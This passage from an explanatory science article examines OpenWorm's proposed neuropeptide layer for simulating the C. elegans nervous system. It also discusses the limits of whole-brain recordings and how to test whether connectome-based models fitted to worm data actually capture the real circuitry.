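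In the short-range version of the network, two neurons can be linked only if their fibres run in the same nerve bundle. The mid-range version requires only that they reach the same region of the body (head, midbody or tail). The short-range network contains 34% of all possible links between neurons and the mid-range network 44%, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses.

OpenWorm describes the network as 31,479 "neuropeptide-receptor interactions", and *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, a press release from the study's funder, UKRI, gives the same number. It appears to be a count of neuron pairs with at least one peptide link, because 302 neurons form 90,902 possible directed pairs, and the short-range density of 34.37% gives about 31,200 linked pairs. The count depends on the assumed range of the signals. *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization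 and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) counts 54,035 links from the same source.

The distinction matters for a simulation because many pairs of neurons have several links. In the short-range network, 35% of linked pairs share one peptide-receptor combination, 9% share six or more, and the rest share between two and five, for a total of at least 63,000 separate signals. OpenWorm plans a table of 31,479 rows, each with one peptide and one receptor, which would hold at most half of these signals.

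OpenWorm's other figure, a 5% overlap with the synaptic connectome, is correct for the short-range network, where 1,522 of the pairs with a peptide link, or 5%, also have a chemical synapse. But the worm has only about 2,300 synaptically connected pairs, so about two-thirds of those also have a peptide link. Adding peptides could therefore change how most of the existing synaptic connections behave. Two neurons joined by a synapse are also about twice as likely to have a peptide link as two picked at random, although OpenWorm calls the peptide network "orthogonal" to the wiring.

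These links are inferred from gene activity, and an active gene does not prove that the neuron releases the peptide or that enough of it reaches the receptor to have an effect. The short-range network links a third of all neuron pairs, but Randi's group detected a response by any route in only 6% of the pairs of head neurons they measured. Many inferred links may do little under ordinary conditions, although the group's test was strict and would miss slow effects.

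The high density also makes it less informative that Randi's group found a suitable combination of peptide and receptor in most of the 53 candidate pairs. By the criteria of Ripoll-Sánchez's group, a third or more of randomly chosen pairs would have one too.

### OpenWorm's proposed peptide layer

OpenWorm's toolbox of connectome data already contains this network, but its simulations do not use it. OpenWorm proposed a peptide layer in February 2026, and its roadmap lists the layer as not yet built. The plan has four steps:

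dP/dt = k · H(Ca − threshold) − P/τ

P(target) = P · exp(−distance/λ)

dR/dt = k(on) · P(target) · (1 − R) − k(off) · R

g = g(baseline) · (1 + m · R)

A neuron releases peptide at rate k while its calcium is above a threshold (H is 1 above it and 0 below). The peptide concentration P decays with a time constant τ of 10 to 100 seconds. The second equation reduces the signal with distance, and the third gives the fraction R of receptors that are active. The active receptors raise or lower the conductance g of an ion channel by an amount that depends on m. The developers considered simulating diffusion in three dimensions but rejected it because it would take too much computation and because nobody knows the diffusion rates well.

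The length λ determines how quickly the signal fades. OpenWorm proposes 5 micrometres (µm) for short-range links, 20 for mid-range and 100 for long-range. The table gives the fraction of the signal that remains.

| Distance | λ = 5 µm | λ = 20 µm | λ = 100 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 100 µm | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.37 |
| 500 µm | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

OpenWorm defines short-range as under 10 µm, mid-range as 10 to 50 µm and long-range as more than 50 µm. At 20 µm, the choice of category changes the signal about 45-fold. OpenWorm attributes these categories to Ripoll-Sánchez's group, but that group based its categories on nerve bundles and body regions. A bundle such as the ventral nerve cord runs along much of the worm, so two neurons with a short-range link in the original network could be 100 µm apart. At that distance, OpenWorm's rule would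 reduce the signal to almost nothing.

OpenWorm also plans to give each neuron a single position, although a neuron can release peptides along its fibres. Several of the best-connected neurons in the peptide network, including PVQ and PVR, have their cell bodies in the tail and send long fibres to the nerve ring in the head. If the simulation measures distance from the cell body, these neurons would have almost no effect there.

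The binding rate k(on) is just as uncertain. The text of the plan gives about 10³ per molar per second, while its sample code uses 10⁶. For a peptide at 500 nanomolar, with the code's k(off) of 0.1 per second, the lower rate leaves about 0.5% of receptors active once the system has settled, so the peptide does practically nothing, while the higher rate leaves 83% active. The developers also acknowledge that they do not know whether many peptides are excitatory or inhibitory. They suggest inferring the sign from mutant worms or related mammalian receptors, and testing both possibilities.

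The main proposed test is a good idea. It would run the simulation with and without peptides and compare the differences with those Randi's group measured between normal worms and unc-31 mutants. The target is a correlation above 0.3 between the two sets of differences, which is modest, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation.

As written, however, the test would compare correlations between OpenWorm's simulated neurons with the responses to stimulation that Randi's group measured. These can differ because two neurons can be correlated when a third drives both, even if neither affects the other. The developers could fix this by stimulating each simulated neuron in turn. The mutants' impaired monoamine release is harder to deal with. The plan leaves monoamines out, so some of the measured difference may come from signals that the simulation does not contain.

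Peptide signals may also be faster than OpenWorm's plan allows. The plan requires peptide effects to begin after more than one second, because the developers think of peptides as slow modulators. Randi's group found that signals between some of their 53 candidate pairs took less than a second, and that the pairs' timing was similar to that of functional connections in general. The microscope scanned the head only twice a second, so these times come from curves fitted to the responses and are somewhat uncertain. If they are right, a simulation that reproduced the fast signals would fail OpenWorm's timing test.

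OpenWorm also wants to reproduce, to within 30% error, the behaviour of at least three kinds of worm that lack particular peptides. These tests may be less informative than they sound, because peptides often have overlapping functions. In The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome*, the neuroscientist Larry Zweifel says that removing a neuropeptide may do "literally nothing". A model could match that result by giving the peptide no effect.

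The developers defend the plan by arguing that nobody will ever test every link individually, and that a model can help experimenters decide which to test first. They intend to begin with one family of peptides and add the rest only if that works. This is sensible, but even the first stage needs much longer simulations. OpenWorm estimates that computing 15 milliseconds of simulated time with peptides switched on would take 15 to 25 minutes. At that rate, simulating the 30 seconds that Randi's group recorded after each stimulation would take three to five weeks, although a run without the simulated body might be much faster.

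## Fitting the model to recordings and judging whether it works

A worm model that includes peptides has thousands of unknown parameters, and nobody is going to measure each one. Modellers therefore estimate most of them by fitting, which means adjusting them until the simulated neurons act like recorded ones. The ideal dataset, which does not exist, would contain the voltage of every neuron, recorded simultaneously in a freely moving worm for long enough to include its slow changes of state. It would also show the effect of stimulating and silencing each neuron, and include a wiring map of the same worm.

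### The recordings that exist

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. Larval zebrafish come closest, with about 80% of the brain recorded. The figure for the worm is about 50%, even though it has only 302 neurons.

Each recording captures a different subset of the worm's neurons, and researchers partly make up for this by combining recordings from different worms. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) used 21 recordings, and a typical neuron appeared in 18 of them. Even then, researchers could reliably identify only 189 neurons in the head and 42 in the tail. The other 71 of the worm's 302 neurons probably include most of the motor neurons along the body, which make up nearly all of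 OpenWorm's crawling circuit.

Pooling recordings across worms works only if the same neuron follows the same rules in every worm. This is a reasonable starting assumption because worms have a standard set of cells and largely standard wiring. But Randi's group found that stimulating the same neuron sometimes had opposite effects in different worms. The average of those effects could be close to zero, which would describe none of the animals. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* adds that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so even repeated trials on one animal may not measure quite the same nervous system.

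Almost all of these recordings are of calcium. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity*, related calcium to voltage with

τ · d[Ca]/dt + [Ca] = g(V)

where g is close to zero at low voltages and rises smoothly at higher ones. Calcium follows the voltage with a delay set by τ, so fast changes largely disappear. If τ were one second (an illustrative value) and g roughly a straight line, a voltage rhythm at the crawling frequency of 0.5 hertz would appear in the calcium at 30% of the size of a very slow change. A rhythm at 5 hertz would appear at 3%. The microscope in these recordings also scanned the worm only four times a second, which is too slow to follow any rhythm above 2 hertz.

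Mi's group worked backwards through this equation, using the calcium signals of about 170 neurons to infer the voltages of 300 at 160 time steps per second. They could compare the model's calcium with the recordings, but they had no voltage measurements to check its voltages. Different voltage traces can produce almost the same calcium trace, so a good calcium match leaves the fast voltage changes uncertain.

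Many experimenters also hold the worm still, because a moving head is hard to image. A worm that cannot bend gets none of the usual feedback from its body. Atanas and colleagues recorded across the brain in freely moving worms. However, the best evidence of how neurons affect one another is the stimulation atlas from Randi's group, which comes from immobilised worms.

### What researchers propose to measure

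Haspel, Boyden and colleagues wrote of OpenWorm in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that "data was the limiting factor all along". They propose to stimulate and record every neuron, in enough combinations to learn how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. The measured relationship would include the effects of ion channels and peptides, so they would not need to know which ones produce it. This would avoid much of the guesswork in OpenWorm's approach, but the resulting model could not predict the effect of blocking a particular channel with a drug.

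Haspel's group estimates that one continuously running microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year, which leaves about ten and a half minutes per worm. At the pace of Randi's experiment, one stimulation every 30 seconds, that would allow about a million stimulations a year, or eleven or twelve for each of the roughly 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons. This is ample for pairs, but there are about 4.5 million possible groups of three neurons, and stimulating each group once would take one microscope more than four years. The group would run several microscopes in parallel. Ten minutes is also short for studying roaming and dwelling, so some worms would need longer sessions.

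Studying more worms would not solve the problem of combining data from different animals, so Zanichelli's group want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals, starting with small animals such as the worm. They expect this to show which biological details a faithful emulation needs. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2026), Boyden and colleagues also argue for studying a whole small brain from the bottom up, and outline how the approach might extend to zebrafish, mice and eventually humans.

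### Different models that fit the same data

Better data matter because a model can fit a recording perfectly and still be wrong about the circuit. Scientists call this underdetermination. Suppose that neuron A affects neuron D by two routes, one through B and one through C. An experimenter stimulates A and measures a total effect on D of 1. The wiring diagram shows both routes but not their strengths. If the effects simply add up, all three of these models fit:

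| Effect through B | Effect through C | Total effect on D | Effect left after silencing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The models all predict the same result when someone stimulates A and records D with B intact. Without B, they predict different results. A has almost no effect on D in the first model, but inhibits D in the third. Repeating the original experiment in a thousand worms would measure A's total effect on D more precisely but would not help to choose between the models.

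Silencing B would settle the matter, as would recording how strongly A affects B and then stimulating B to measure its effect on D. Passive recordings are much less helpful. Haspel's group consider it "essentially impossible" to estimate the interactions between neurons from behaviour or even from ongoing activity, because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same result. A model with the wrong routes could therefore pass OpenWorm's correlation test.

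Theory gives some reason for optimism about recording only part of a nervous system. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained one simulated network to imitate another that had identical connections and weights but neurons with different properties. The shared wiring often left the activity poorly determined. When the researchers also gave the imitator the activity of a small subset of neurons, it could predict the rest, but only if it had the connectome. Their theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording.

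This suggests that recording half the worm's neurons might be enough, if they are the right half. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar assumed that the weights were known, whereas a worm modeller has only contact counts and, for many synapses, doesn't know whether they are excitatory or inhibitory. Their networks also had no peptides acting outside the wiring. With these extra unknowns, the worm would probably need more recordings than the theory suggests.

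### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Behaviour constrains a model even less than neural activity does, because it's the combined output of many neurons. The designers of an earlier virtual worm at Hiroshima University did not know the strengths of its connections, so they used machine learning to find strengths that produced the behaviour they wanted. This can show that a circuit is capable of the behaviour, but since the strengths were trained to produce it, success is only weak evidence that they are right.

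The digital sphinx, which linked a worm connectome to a walking fly body, is a more extreme case. Tuthill and colleagues kept the parameters of the worm network fixed and trained only the artificial networks that linked it to the body. They were already working on it when the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video, and they posted their preprint about two weeks later. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy and said that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

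Reviewers for the journal eLife liked the demonstration but found gaps in it. Tuthill's group suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome, but did not test one. The first reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network or shuffle its connections. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the connectome contributed anything to the walking.

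Two reviewers also doubted that the model was entirely meaningless. A worm's crawling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic, so the trained network might have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuit and converted it into steps. A behaviour such as navigating by sight might have been much harder to produce from a worm's connectome. These are fair objections to the researchers' description of their model, but if a rhythm from the wrong animal is enough to produce realistic walking, then such walking cannot show that a model has the right nervous system. The third reviewer asked the harder question of how the researchers could have discovered that their model was wrong if they had not built it that way on purpose.

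In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model with a much stronger biological basis. They gave its neurons realistic branching shapes, connected them according to the connectome, and adjusted the connections until the correlations between the neurons' activity resembled those in recordings. They then placed the network in a simulated body that could sense and move through its surroundings. The virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive target, much as real worms do.

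Even so, the model matches the recorded correlations because it was fitted to them, and several different circuits could have matched them too. Zhao's group also changed parts of the simulated nervous system to see how its activity and the simulated worm's movement would change. This is a better use of the model because experimenters can check its predictions by making the same changes in a living worm.

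### The case for the wiring

The connectome is still useful, and the best evidence for this comes from models that have to predict data they were not fitted to. Mi's group hid the activity of some neurons while training their model, then tested how well it predicted that activity. They did the same with whole worms. Versions in which only neurons with a known synapse could affect each other predicted both the hidden neurons and the hidden worms significantly better than versions in which any neuron could affect any other. This was true even though the researchers had supplied almost no information about which synapses excite and which inhibit.

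Kinger's group instead estimated from activity alone which neurons influence which others, at delays of a quarter of a second and longer. They then compared their estimates with the connectome and found a better match than earlier methods had achieved. They show mathematically that neurons missing from the recordings add an error to each estimate, but argue that this error should be small in an animal with so few neurons.

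The strongest result comes from Creamer and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint first posted in November 2024 and revised in May 2026. They fitted their model to part of the stimulation data from Randi's group. In simplified form, it is

x(t + 1) = W · x(t) + stimulus + noise

Here x lists the activity of all the neurons, and W contains each neuron's effect on every other neuron. Creamer's group fixed an entry in W at zero wherever the connectome shows no synapse. A signal can still travel between neurons with no direct connection, because it moves one synapse further at each time step. In the earlier example, A would affect B and C at the first step and D at the second.

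The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of worms left out of the fit. Before the revision, they reported that the model captured the responses 92% as well as the worms' own responses could be reproduced. When they shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model did much worse. The Transmitter reports that a model with no restriction on its connections also performed poorly. Adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve the predictions.

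This is good evidence that the wiring matters. A model that is too flexible can fit chance patterns in the training data, and the connectome evidently constrains the model in a way that reduces this overfitting. The result also suggests that the poor predictions Randi's group got from their fitted model may have been due less to the connectome than to how they turned it into equations or fitted them.

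The 92% score is easy to misread because it is relative to how well the worms agree with one another. If the average responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model that scored 92% would have a correlation of 0.46 with the second group's responses and would account for only about a fifth of their variation. Some of the remaining variation would be measurement noise, which no model should reproduce, but some could be real differences between animals.

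The fit may also hide signals that travel outside the synapses. If two neurons are linked by both a synapse and a peptide, the fitted weight would combine the two effects. Creamer thinks extrasynaptic signalling may not account for most communication in the worm, but that "for any individual connection it may be very important". Creamer also says that differences between animals could make such signals look less common than they are. One test would be to fit the model to normal worms, remove the suspected peptide effects, and see whether it can then predict the responses of unc-31 mutants.

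Cornelia Bargmann defends the connectome on more practical grounds, as a guide to experiments. Researchers can use it to see which neurons could carry a signal, and therefore which to silence or record first. But she and Marder had also written that a wiring diagram would not be enough to work out the dynamics of even two neurons, a remark that Haspel's group quote. In the example with A and D, the diagram doesn't show how strong either route is, but without it nobody would know to test B and C.

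### Tests that a fitted model could fail

Zanichelli's group say that brain emulation still has no standard criteria for success, and that predicting activity is too easy a test by itself. The minimum test is to leave some animals out of the fit and predict their activity, which shows whether the model has learned something that worms have in common. Both Mi's group and Creamer's did this.

If researchers stimulate the same neuron in the worms they use for fitting and the worms they use for testing, the fitting data already include the typical response to that stimulation. For a stricter test, they could leave out every trial in which they stimulated that neuron, fit the model to the other trials, and check whether it predicts the response.

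*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared a simpler network model of the mouse cortex with one that had more biological detail. The simpler model matched unseen recordings of ordinary activity more closely, but it was worse at predicting the effects of disturbing neurons with light. Someone who had tested only ordinary activity would have chosen the wrong model. Two features improved the predictions most: each neuron could only excite or only inhibit, and inhibitory neurons could not reach other areas of the cortex. Several other realistic features made no significant difference or made the predictions worse.

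Silencing a neuron can reveal differences between models that stimulating it may not. The models in the table all predict the same response when A is stimulated, and their predictions differ only when B is removed. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in Creamer's study, suggests starting with part of the nervous system whose pathways biologists already understand fairly well, such as the senses. A modeller could then check whether a correct prediction comes from the correct pathway.

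A scrambled-wiring control tests whether the connectome is responsible for the model's success. The modeller shuffles the connections, fits the new network as carefully as the original and runs the same tests. OpenWorm could try this fairly easily with its crawling circuit, since c302 lets users switch connectomes. The fitting would need to include the signs of the connections and the pulses that start the rhythm. If the shuffled network then crawled as well as the original, the crawling would be no evidence that the worm's own wiring was needed.
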